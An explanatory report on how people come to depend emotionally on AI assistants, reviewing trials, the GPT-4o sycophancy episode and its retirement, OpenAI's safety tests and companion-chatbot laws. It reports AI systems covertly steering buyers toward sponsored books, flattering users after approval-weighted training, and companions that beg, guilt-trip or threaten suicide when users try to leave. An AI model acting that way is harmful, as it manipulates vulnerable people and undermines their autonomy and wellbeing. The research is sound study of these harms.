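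The European Union has a narrower rule. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It covers techniques that have this effect as well as those that aim at it. Article 5 separately bans exploiting weaknesses that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

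The covert book assistant would probably meet the first conditions. It had instructions to hide its purpose and nearly doubled the share of people who chose sponsored books, compared with search. But an unwanted book costing less than $10 is hardly significant harm. A regulator might argue that small losses across millions of buyers add up, since the text also refers to harm to groups. Under the Act's introductory text, however, common and lawful commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Older EU consumer law, which restricts hidden advertising, would be a more natural remedy for the book buyer.

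An assistant that covertly steered a retired owner's savings into a ruinous investment would come much closer to the banned conduct. A regulator would probably need the assistant's instructions and conversation records to prove the steering, because few victims would know to complain. In the book trial, about 85 per cent of the people the assistant covertly steered reported no bias.

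## Emotional dependence: how it forms and what studies have found

The book assistant steered readers because its instructions told it to sell, but emotional dependence can develop without any such instruction. For example, an owner might ask an agent for help with a tense email to a colleague, explain what the colleague did and get a sympathetic reply. Some months later, the owner might be taking most worries to the agent first.

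That habit counts as emotional dependence only if the owner finds it hard to reduce or if it displaces other support. Heavy use isn't enough by itself, and nor is fondness:

| What the owner does | What to call it |
|---|---|
| Asks the agent 60 questions a day about work | Frequent use |
| Would miss bill payments without the agent's reminders | Practical reliance |
| Feels fond of the agent but sees friends as often as before | Attachment |
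| Has tried to stop confiding in the agent every night and keeps going back | Emotional dependence |
| No longer phones a sister because the agent is easier to talk to | Emotional dependence |

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions in *From Reliance to Overreliance*. They call emotional reliance a problem when it becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy, and they include people who hand important judgments to the AI. They treat harm as a separate question because heavy reliance on a chatbot doesn't always cause harm, and a chatbot can upset someone who hardly relies on it.

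### How researchers measure it

Most studies use questionnaires. Some add a small test of behaviour or examine people's conversations. These are typical measures, with the questions paraphrased except where quoted:

| Measure | What participants answer or do |
|---|---|
| Loneliness (UCLA scale) | Say how often statements such as "I lack companionship" apply to them |
| Social contact (Lubben scale) | Count the relatives and friends they hear from or could ask for help |
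| Separation distress | Rate how sad they felt when their conversations with the AI ended |
| Reliance | Rate how much they wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, and whether they acted on its advice |
| Preferred source of support | Say whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI |
| Goodbye test | Choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI |

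The questions about distress and reliance, and the goodbye test, come from an experiment reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025).

None of these measures covers the whole definition. Sadness at a goodbye is a sign of attachment, and loneliness has many causes unrelated to AI. Researchers could ask more directly whether people had tried to cut down and failed, or whom they had stopped talking to. Even then, people may not notice that they have drifted away from a friend.

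### From a task to a habit

The usual picture of dependence begins with a lonely person downloading a companion app. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that it more often begins with an ordinary task on a general assistant. Suppose an owner has quarrelled with a partner and wants help writing an apology:

1. **Availability.** It is one in the morning, and the owner's friends are asleep. The assistant answers at once.
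2. **Disclosure.** The assistant needs to know what happened in order to write the apology. Telling it is less embarrassing than telling a friend, and doesn't burden anyone.
3. **Validation.** The draft comes with a remark that anyone would have felt hurt. The owner feels better and says more.
4. **Remembered detail.** A week later, the assistant refers to the quarrel without being reminded, so the owner doesn't have to explain it again.
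5. **A changed habit.** The owner now expects these conversations to help, and opens the assistant next time before thinking of a friend.

Shi and colleagues call the last step path dependence, meaning that an early choice makes the same choice more likely later. People form habits with human confidants in the same way, but the researchers expect the habit to be stronger with an assistant because it is never busy, tired or distracted, as friends sometimes are. Companies that measure success by return visits also have a reason to make the assistant agreeable and flattering.

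There is good evidence that much emotional use of AI happens on general assistants. Kirk and colleagues surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults and found that 33 per cent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4 per cent did so daily. Most had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and about 5 per cent had used a product designed for companionship. Shi and colleagues cite company reports that about 3 per cent of conversations with ChatGPT and Claude are for emotional support.

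The evidence for the fourth step is weaker. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, some participants talked to a model that could draw on their earlier conversations and others to one that couldn't. Participants easily noticed the difference, rating the model's memory at 83.6 out of 100 with access and 33.0 without. Memory made them see the AI as slightly more of a friend, but it had little or no effect on most outcomes. A warm manner may have some of the same effect as memory, because people thought friendlier models knew them better even when the models had no memory of earlier conversations.

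### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

The best-known experiment on how emotional dependence forms is a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups. Each group used one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) for one of three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Participants were to talk to ChatGPT for about five minutes a day, and together they exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it.

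The team measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use. In the current version of the paper, the assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these outcomes, though the conversations differed between groups. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whatever their group.

The trial can't show that heavy use made people worse off, because the researchers assigned the mode and the topic but participants decided how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT for an hour every night and also reported feeling lonelier, with the break-up causing both. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would not remove this problem, since the break-up came later. Loneliness and use could also increase each other, if lonely people talked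 to ChatGPT more and then had less time for friends.

The other result is limited because all nine groups used ChatGPT. If four weeks of use had made everyone equally lonelier, or helped everyone equally, comparing the groups would have shown no difference. The trial therefore suggests that voice or text, and personal or impersonal topics, made no large difference over a month. It provides little evidence about whether people would have been better off without the chatbot. With about 109 people in each group, it could also have missed small differences between particular combinations.

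A later trial at the University of British Columbia did include people who didn't use a chatbot. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot helped no more than the journal did.

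404 Media describes another study from the same laboratory, in which researchers checked in with more than 2,000 people every three months for a year. People who reported using chatbots more also reported more loneliness. This matches the pattern of voluntary use in the MIT trial, and the study ran much longer, but its participants also chose how much to use chatbots.

### A changed preference without a measured loss

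Shi and colleagues, who include two members of the MIT team, use the same four-week trial as their main evidence for path dependence. They look at a different outcome. At the start and end of the month, participants said whether they would prefer to discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Their answers changed as follows:

| Assigned conversations | Preference for a human | Preference for AI |
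|---|---|---|
| Personal | Down 10.3% | Up 11.6% |
| Open-ended | Down 5.4% | Up 9.5% |
| Non-personal | Almost no change | Almost no change |

This comparison is stronger in one respect than the finding about heavy use, because the researchers assigned the topics at random. If people had just become more comfortable with AI during that month, the non-personal group should have changed too. But Shi and colleagues give no significance test for the differences. They also say the chatbot had no special emotional design, which is slightly overstated because one of the three modes was an "engaging voice".

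Both papers can be right, because a person can become more willing to confide in an AI without becoming lonelier, feeling dependent or seeing less of other people. A month of successful conversations about personal matters would naturally raise participants' opinion of the AI as a listener. Shi and colleagues would probably reply that the social harm comes later, after people have acted on their new preference in many small choices. That is plausible, but four weeks is too short to test it, and people may not act on their stated preference when something goes wrong.

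The trial therefore supports the claim that confiding in a chatbot makes people more inclined to do it again. It did not measure enough to support the larger claim that routine use redirects people's relationships. Fang and colleagues did measure contact with real people, and found that the assigned topic had no significant effect on it.

### Varying how hard the model seeks a relationship

Kirk and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, changed the model's manner instead of the topic alone. They used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, and a technique called a steering vector. This is a list of numbers $v$ that pushes the model's internal calculations $h$ towards a chosen trait:

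$$h' = h + \lambda v.$$

The steered trait was relationship-seeking, which included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. The multiplier $\lambda$ set its strength. At −1 the model was cold and formal, at 0 it behaved as released, and at +1 it was intensely warm and personal. The team used five versions. Steering gave them finer control than written instructions would have, and participants couldn't easily change the model's behaviour through conversation.

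In the main experiment, 2,028 people talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team also randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional topics or UK politics, with or without memory of earlier chats. In a second study, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100:

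| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 points |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, not significant |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on it | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Attachment peaked at a moderate dose, $\lambda = 0.5$. At full strength the model put people off, perhaps because strong displays of emotion from a machine seemed false. The team tested only five doses, so the true peak could be slightly higher or lower. They also had another language model score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The scores rose each year, and the median 2025 model scored about 0.28, roughly midway between the unaltered Llama model and the peak.

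Talking about emotional matters instead of politics raised reliance by 8.6 points, about three times as much as a relationship-seeking manner did.

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it, and in addictions the wanting can persist after the liking fades. Kirk and colleagues saw a mild version of this. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of conversations increased, and did so faster with relationship-seeking models. Much of that increase came in the last week, when participants knew they would soon lose access, so it may partly reflect the end of the study.

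The team classed 23 per cent of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, but a quarter of people would fit that description if wanting and liking each rose or fell by chance. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. About one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional instead of political. Showing the pattern for a month is much less serious than being unable to stop using the AI.

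At the end of the study, 44 per cent of participants chose to say goodbye to the AI, although doing so took extra time. They had reported much more distress at parting than those who did not. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single conversation.

This attachment did not measurably improve wellbeing. Relationship-seeking models slightly improved people's mood just after a conversation, by 2.5 points, but the benefit shrank over the month. They had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or social connection, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small average effects. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

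That last difference doesn't necessarily mean that emotional conversations did harm. Compared with people who had only one conversation, those who discussed emotions for a month were no worse off, while those who discussed politics were somewhat better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations kept people from doing something more useful. But they didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, so the comparison is tentative. This experiment also had no group that avoided chatbots altogether.

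### Companions that discourage leaving

Some commercial companions try to stop users from ending a conversation, which the models in these trials didn't do. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats, so the researchers could read what the companions had said as well as hear what users remembered.

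The companions coaxed people into continuing, claimed to need their care and escalated the relationship without being asked. Some begged for love or pressed for unwanted sexual conversations. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour "relationship-based deceptive patterns", because it benefits the product by using people's wish to look after a relationship.

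This is manipulation by the rough test given earlier, since few users would stay out of guilt if they remembered that the program couldn't be hurt. The study is less convincing about intent. Companies that sell companions profit when people stay, but a model might also have learned melodramatic break-ups from fiction, without anyone designing them. The study also can't show how common the behaviour is, because it had only 16 volunteers, recruited through online communities and their own public posts.

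Nguyen and colleagues studied a larger collection of conversations donated by users of Character.AI and Replika. They read 114 transcripts from 110 adults, leaving out those that consisted only of role-play, and coded each message for 14 behaviours related to overreliance. At least one behaviour appeared in 63.2 per cent of transcripts, but in only 9.8 per cent of the users' messages. Five transcripts contained 61 per cent of the messages with such behaviour.

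The figure of 63.2 per cent greatly overstates how many people were dependent. The most common behaviour was treating the AI as a genuine companion, such as when a user asked a chatbot about its life as a spy. Of the behaviours closest to dependence as defined here, a statement that the user had no need to talk to other people appeared in only five transcripts, and compulsive returning appeared in only one. Transcripts are also poor evidence of these behaviours, because half of the histories with usable dates covered only a few hours, and a chat log rarely shows whom the user has stopped seeing.

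Nguyen and colleagues found signs of harm in 12 transcripts, or 10.5 per cent. A man who had just told Replika that his wife was unfaithful became distressed when it asked for his name. A woman felt guilty about not making enough time for her AI companion. Harm often appeared alongside overreliance, partly because the study's list of harms includes "dependency" and "attachment". The researchers don't claim that the reliance caused the harm.

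### Evidence that chatbots help

Some people do get comfort from these conversations. The woman who felt guilty had earlier told her companion that it had helped keep her alive. Another user in the same collection couldn't afford a therapist and said that talking to a chatbot gave her relief. Her chatbot also encouraged her to seek human support rather than displacing it, and she said that following its advice to talk to others had helped her.

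PsyPost reports on a study that found interacting with Replika can alleviate loneliness. Research that Shi and colleagues review also finds that people often rate AI replies as more supportive than human ones, and Kirk and colleagues' trial found better mood. Short-term comfort is therefore fairly well established. A lasting benefit is much less well established, since neither the UBC trial nor Kirk and colleagues' trial found one. In the UBC trial, contact with a stranger by phone helped more than the chatbot did.

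Averages may hide larger benefits for some people. A nationally representative sample includes many people who weren't lonely, and first-year students are surrounded by potential friends. A housebound person with nobody to text might benefit even if the people in these samples did not. Calling every strong attachment a disorder would be unhelpful to such a person.

Averages can also hide serious harm. Shi and colleagues quote the Senate testimony of the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to the testimony, the chatbot presented itself as knowing him better than his brother did. One case can't show how often this happens or what part the chatbot played, but a supervised trial in which adults use a chatbot for five minutes a day would be unlikely to reveal such a risk.

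### From chatbots to personal agents

These studies tested conversation. The chatbots didn't pay participants' bills or answer their mail, so applying the results to personal agents requires some inference.

The path from using a chatbot for tasks to confiding in it probably carries over best to agents. An agent does more tasks than a chatbot, so its owner has more occasions to start confiding in it. It may also learn about personal problems without being told, for example by reading an angry message from the owner's partner while sorting email. Some agents also start conversations, as xAI's Grok Bot did when it offered regular check-ins.

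An agent would also be harder to leave than a companion app. Someone who wants to stop confiding in a companion app can delete it, but deleting an agent that also manages their calendar, bills and travel bookings means rebuilding those arrangements. An owner who relies on the agent for these tasks could remain in daily contact with something they are trying to use less for comfort.

But people may become less dependent on an agent they use only for practical tasks. In the MIT trial, people who discussed only non-personal topics hardly changed their preference for human support. An owner who uses an agent only for invoices and train tickets may never begin to confide in it. An agent could also help its owner stay in touch with other people by suggesting a time for lunch with a friend or sending a birthday reminder.

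The weak effect of memory in Kirk and colleagues' experiment may not carry over to personal agents. Their model could draw on at most four weeks of short conversations, whereas an agent can also read its owner's mail and calendar. It could ask how a hospital appointment went even if the owner had never mentioned it.

### Does attachment make owners easier to mislead?

Owners who are emotionally attached to an assistant might check its advice less carefully, and those who have lost touch with family have fewer people who might spot a fraud. To test directly whether attachment makes people more likely to follow bad advice, researchers could make some participants fond of an assistant, give everyone the same bad advice and compare how many in each group followed it. Kirk and colleagues made some participants fond of an assistant but did not test how they responded to bad advice.

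The relationship-seeking models raised the reliance score, which covers both acting on the AI's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it. Following sound advice would also raise the score. Participants rated these models no more helpful than the colder ones, so they don't seem to have thought the advice was better. Participants were also slightly more comfortable sharing personal information with these models, which would give a manipulator more to use, although personal details added little in the persuasion trials.

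In the transcripts that Nguyen and colleagues read, users treated the AI's personal advice as trustworthy in 22 cases and gave it authority over emotional judgments in 13. One woman told her chatbot that she would hold it responsible if she and her boyfriend broke up and things went badly. But she also rejected some of what it said, objecting when she felt it was blaming her and telling it that she didn't need rescuing.

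In the MIT trial, Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted the chatbot more tended to be more dependent on it. Dependence may build trust, but trusting people may also be more likely to become dependent. If the second explanation is right, some attached owners were easy to mislead before they grew attached.

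## Limiting emotional dependence: design, testing and law

How a developer trains an assistant to talk affects how attached people become to it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing its release.

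### How training on approval can reward flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with the April update. Late in training, the model's replies receive scores on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The developer decides how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

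Suppose someone asks whether to leave a steady job to sell an unpromising invention. With invented scores, the totals might look like this:

| Reply | Main signal | User approval | Total if approval counts for 10% | Total if approval counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

Once approval counts for half the total, training favours the flattering reply, even though nobody at the company wanted flattery.

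OpenAI's early assessment is that the approval signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI also saw cases where the model's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it generally.

The checks before release had a similar weakness. The update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. People tend to like flattery, so a trial that measures what they like is a poor way to detect it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later admitted that this was the wrong decision, began adding sycophancy tests, and promised to block future releases over bad behaviour even if user trials went well.

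### The removal of GPT-4o

Many users were fond of GPT-4o, but OpenAI removed it for most of them when launching GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days of the #keep4o protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13 per cent described relying on it for work, and 6 per cent did both. Many people also resented having no say. Lai argues that this resentment helped turn private complaints into a protest about users' rights, although the data show only an association.

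On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT for a second time on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models offered friendlier styles and controls for warmth. The share was presumably higher among the paying users who could choose it. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save GPT-4o, and that one woman told the BBC she was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband, Barry. By then, OpenAI faced several wrongful-death lawsuits that mentioned the model.

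*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users tried to build their own versions of GPT-4o before the deadline. They couldn't recreate it exactly for long. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) explains that on 17 February OpenAI withdrew the developer version that matched ChatGPT's more recent GPT-4o, though it still offered one from November 2024. OpenAI had made GPT-5.1 warmer partly in response to the first protest, but it removed that model too on 11 March, about four months after its release, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

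Wu collected 61,846 posts from the campaign and found complaints about both the removal of GPT-4o and earlier changes to it. In September 2025, for example, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch to another model partway through an emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI meant this as a safety measure, but a user confiding in GPT-4o might have felt that a stranger had taken over.

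*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests treating the protest as grief over a lost attachment, not as a rational judgement that the new models were less capable. Lai's figures support a mix of causes, since some people had built their work around GPT-4o. Lai and Wu studied posts from a campaign, which can't show how common such grief was among ordinary users or how long it lasted. But the posts show that ending an attachment can hurt, and developers should weigh this harm when considering any measure that changes or removes a companion.

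### How OpenAI tests for emotional reliance

In October 2025 OpenAI made emotional reliance part of its standard safety testing. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a guide that separates healthy use from concerning patterns, such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. More than 170 mental health clinicians supported the wider project.

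The tests score the model's replies and don't measure whether users become dependent. OpenAI gives an example of a good reply to a user who says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model thanks the user, says it is there to add to what other people give them, and asks what makes these conversations easier. The model would presumably fail if it agreed that people were a disappointment and offered to replace them.

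Another language model does the routine scoring. A reply passes if it doesn't break OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the pass rate rose from 50.7 per cent for the August version of GPT-5 to 97.6 per cent for the October version. Those figures exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI built the test around cases its existing models had handled badly. In a fairer comparison, clinicians found 42 per cent fewer undesirable answers from the October version than from GPT-4o. Across all the mental health topics, clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so even experts don't share one clear standard.

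Later tests use whole conversations. A simulated user responds to what the model says and tries to draw it into bad replies, and the score is the share of the model's messages that break no rule. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) explains that this can reveal problems that appear only over a long exchange. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on its August models, gives these scores for emotional reliance:

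| Model | Messages that broke no rule |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 96.5% |

OpenAI found no statistically significant decline from the June update to GPT-5.6 Sol, and no increase in undesirable replies when it tested the new model with real users. In a separate test against stricter rules for users under 18, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.1 per cent.

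A score of 96.1 per cent for single messages is less reassuring over a long conversation. If each message were independent, the chance of at least one violation in 20 messages would be

$$1 - 0.961^{20} \approx 55\%.$$

Violations should be much rarer in ordinary conversations, because OpenAI deliberately makes the test hard, and they probably cluster in a few conversations. But a person who confides in an assistant every night has so many conversations that they may still encounter some.

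In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi objects that OpenAI's mental health measures test only whether the model violated a policy. A model could pass every time while its users gradually stopped seeing their friends. Researchers would have to track users over time to find out whether better replies reduce dependence.

### How many people show signs of attachment

In its October 2025 report, OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week, and 0.03 per cent of messages, showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". Platformer calculated that 0.15 per cent of users came to 1.2 million people a week, based on ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users.

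The figure could be too high or too low. OpenAI warns that it has to accept some false alarms to catch rare cases. If the system wrongly flagged one unaffected user in a thousand, it would produce about 800,000 false alarms, or two-thirds of the total. But it can also miss cases, because it can only detect what people reveal in conversation.

A weekly figure also doesn't show whether the same people are counted every week. If they are, 1.2 million people may have a lasting problem. If different people are counted each week, many more show signs of attachment over a year, but for most of them the attachment may pass.

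The estimate is far below the 4 per cent of UK adults who told Kirk and colleagues that they used AI daily for company or support. Both figures could be right, because most people who seek comfort from an assistant may still have other support.

### What developers can change

Making models less relationship-seeking has the best evidence as a way to limit emotional dependence. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, colder models left people somewhat less attached without seeming less helpful. But people found them less engaging, which gives companies a reason to make their models warmer. OpenAI now lets users adjust ChatGPT's warmth, but this protects only people who want less of it, and the most attached users may turn it up.

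Break reminders are easy to add, and ChatGPT now shows them during long sessions. OpenAI's report includes no results for them. They seem better suited to a single long session than to a habit of short ones. An owner who confides in an agent for 20 minutes every night would never see a reminder that appears after three hours. Participants in the MIT trial became more willing to confide in AI while using it for about five minutes a day.

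An assistant can also encourage its owner to turn to other people. OpenAI trains its models to do this, and estimates that the share of replies in real use that fell short of its standards on emotional reliance dropped by about 80 per cent. The estimate covers what ChatGPT writes, not whether users contact other people. OpenAI's example reply also tells the user that ChatGPT is available at any time, which is one of the reasons people come to prefer it. Shi and colleagues propose regular prompts to share a worry with a friend, relative or professional. The UBC trial gives some support to the aim, but it tested contact with another student, not a prompt to seek it. Such a prompt could be painful for someone with nobody to call.

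The strongest case is for banning simulated need and guilt. Guilt-tripping users who try to leave is manipulation, and users would lose very little from a ban. Chen and Hiniker point to a precedent in online dating, where the US Federal Trade Commission obtained an order against Match Group's deceptive advertising and made the company simplify cancellation. Their interviews don't test whether stopping such behaviour reduces dependence. A developer could at least check its own product by having simulated users try to leave a thousand times and counting the guilt-tripping replies.

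Shi and colleagues also want regulators to limit how much an assistant remembers between emotionally supportive conversations, because they think memory speeds up attachment. Kirk and colleagues tested this and found that a month of memory had little or no effect on most outcomes, so a strict limit seems premature. It would also be awkward for a personal agent, which might need to remember a hospital appointment to book a taxi but forget that its owner was frightened. Letting owners see and delete what the agent has stored is a milder option that also benefits security.

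Retiring GPT-4o gradually might have spared some of its users distress. Comparing its two removals isn't a fair test, because the second came with about two weeks' notice but affected a smaller group who had already lost the model once. The #keep4o movement still complained in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) that the notice was too short. Lai describes research on the closure of Soulmate, a companion app, after which some users tried to recreate their companion on another service. Letting people take their conversations with them could make that easier, though it could also prolong a dependence they would be better off ending. A developer that believes a model is dangerous can't responsibly keep it running for months to make the ending gradual.

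### What the law requires

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, defines a companion chatbot as one that can give human-like replies, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. The operator must also have a procedure to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

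New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship. Such a system remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about feelings and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. Its operator must have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. The operator must also tell users of any age that they aren't talking to a person. It must do this at the start of a conversation, though once a day is enough, and again every three hours if the conversation continues.

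Both laws exempt some practical tools, so whether they cover a personal agent depends on the product:

| Product | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic companion app | Covered | Covered |
| General assistant with memory that people also confide in | Probably covered | Unclear, because its makers may not have designed it to simulate a relationship |
| Agent that only handles invoices and travel | Probably exempt | Probably exempt |
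| Agent that also asks how its owner is feeling | Probably covered | More likely covered |

Shi and colleagues consider California's definition reasonably broad, but want lawmakers to state clearly that it includes general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. That would settle whether it covers products such as OpenAI's "dots", which are hard to classify as either productivity tools or companions because OpenAI describes them as always-on agents built to handle everything.

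China's rules on human-like interaction services, in force since 15 July 2026, target dependence more directly. In December 2025 the country's internet regulator published a draft that barred providers from designing services to replace social contact or cause addiction. It also required them to watch for signs of dependence, remind users to pause after two hours, let them leave easily and give notice before withdrawing a service. The final wording may differ. The draft covered services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. That would probably have excluded an agent that only pays bills, but could have included one that has a name and a personality and regularly asks about its owner's day.

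The Chinese approach addresses dependence more directly, but a provider can watch for dependence only by analysing its users' most private conversations. The American laws require less surveillance but do less to limit dependence. Their disclosures address the mistaken belief that a chatbot is human, but the people who mourned GPT-4o generally knew it was an AI. Neither American law specifically bans guilt-tripping an adult who tries to leave. The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques might cover this if the harm were serious enough.

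Shi and colleagues argue that SB 243 addresses single conversations, although the harm builds up over months. They would require a notice when a conversation moves from practical help to emotional support, and independent public audits of whether heavy emotional use is associated with less human contact. The notices could become tiresome, and a clumsy one might embarrass someone who had just shared something painful. Audits are the better proposal, because most of the figures on ChatGPT's emotional use come from OpenAI.

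### Protection, choice and the provider's interest

Adults can reasonably object to a company or a legislature deciding whom or what they may confide in. One user in Lai's study called choosing whom to talk to "a basic right". Some people have few alternatives, and talking to a warm chatbot may be the kindest conversation they have all day. OpenAI gave a similar reason, "treating adults like adults", for offering more choice over ChatGPT's personality.

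But people may not be able to judge the effect on themselves. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a four-week trial with 12,365 French adults. Those assigned to have personal conversations with chatbots enjoyed them but became lonelier and spent less time with friends and family than those who carried on as normal. Enjoyment, which is what thumbs-up buttons measure, is therefore weak evidence that such conversations are good for someone.

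Providers profit when people enjoy a product and return to it. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) notes that OpenAI made ChatGPT warmer only weeks after publishing its estimate of heightened attachment. Paying users had asked for the warmth, so the change matched both their wishes and the company's interest. OpenAI has also acted against its short-term interest by withdrawing an update that test users liked and removing a model that some people loved.

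An adult's choice deserves more respect when the provider hasn't manipulated it. A person who selects a warm manner, can see what the assistant remembers and can leave without a plea to stay is choosing more freely than one whose companion threatens suicide. Shi and colleagues would also stop companies from judging emotionally supportive conversations by engagement figures, such as time spent and return visits. Adults could still keep talking, but companies would have one less reason to make stopping difficult. Outsiders would find this hard to enforce, because a company can reward the same behaviour under another name, such as user satisfaction.
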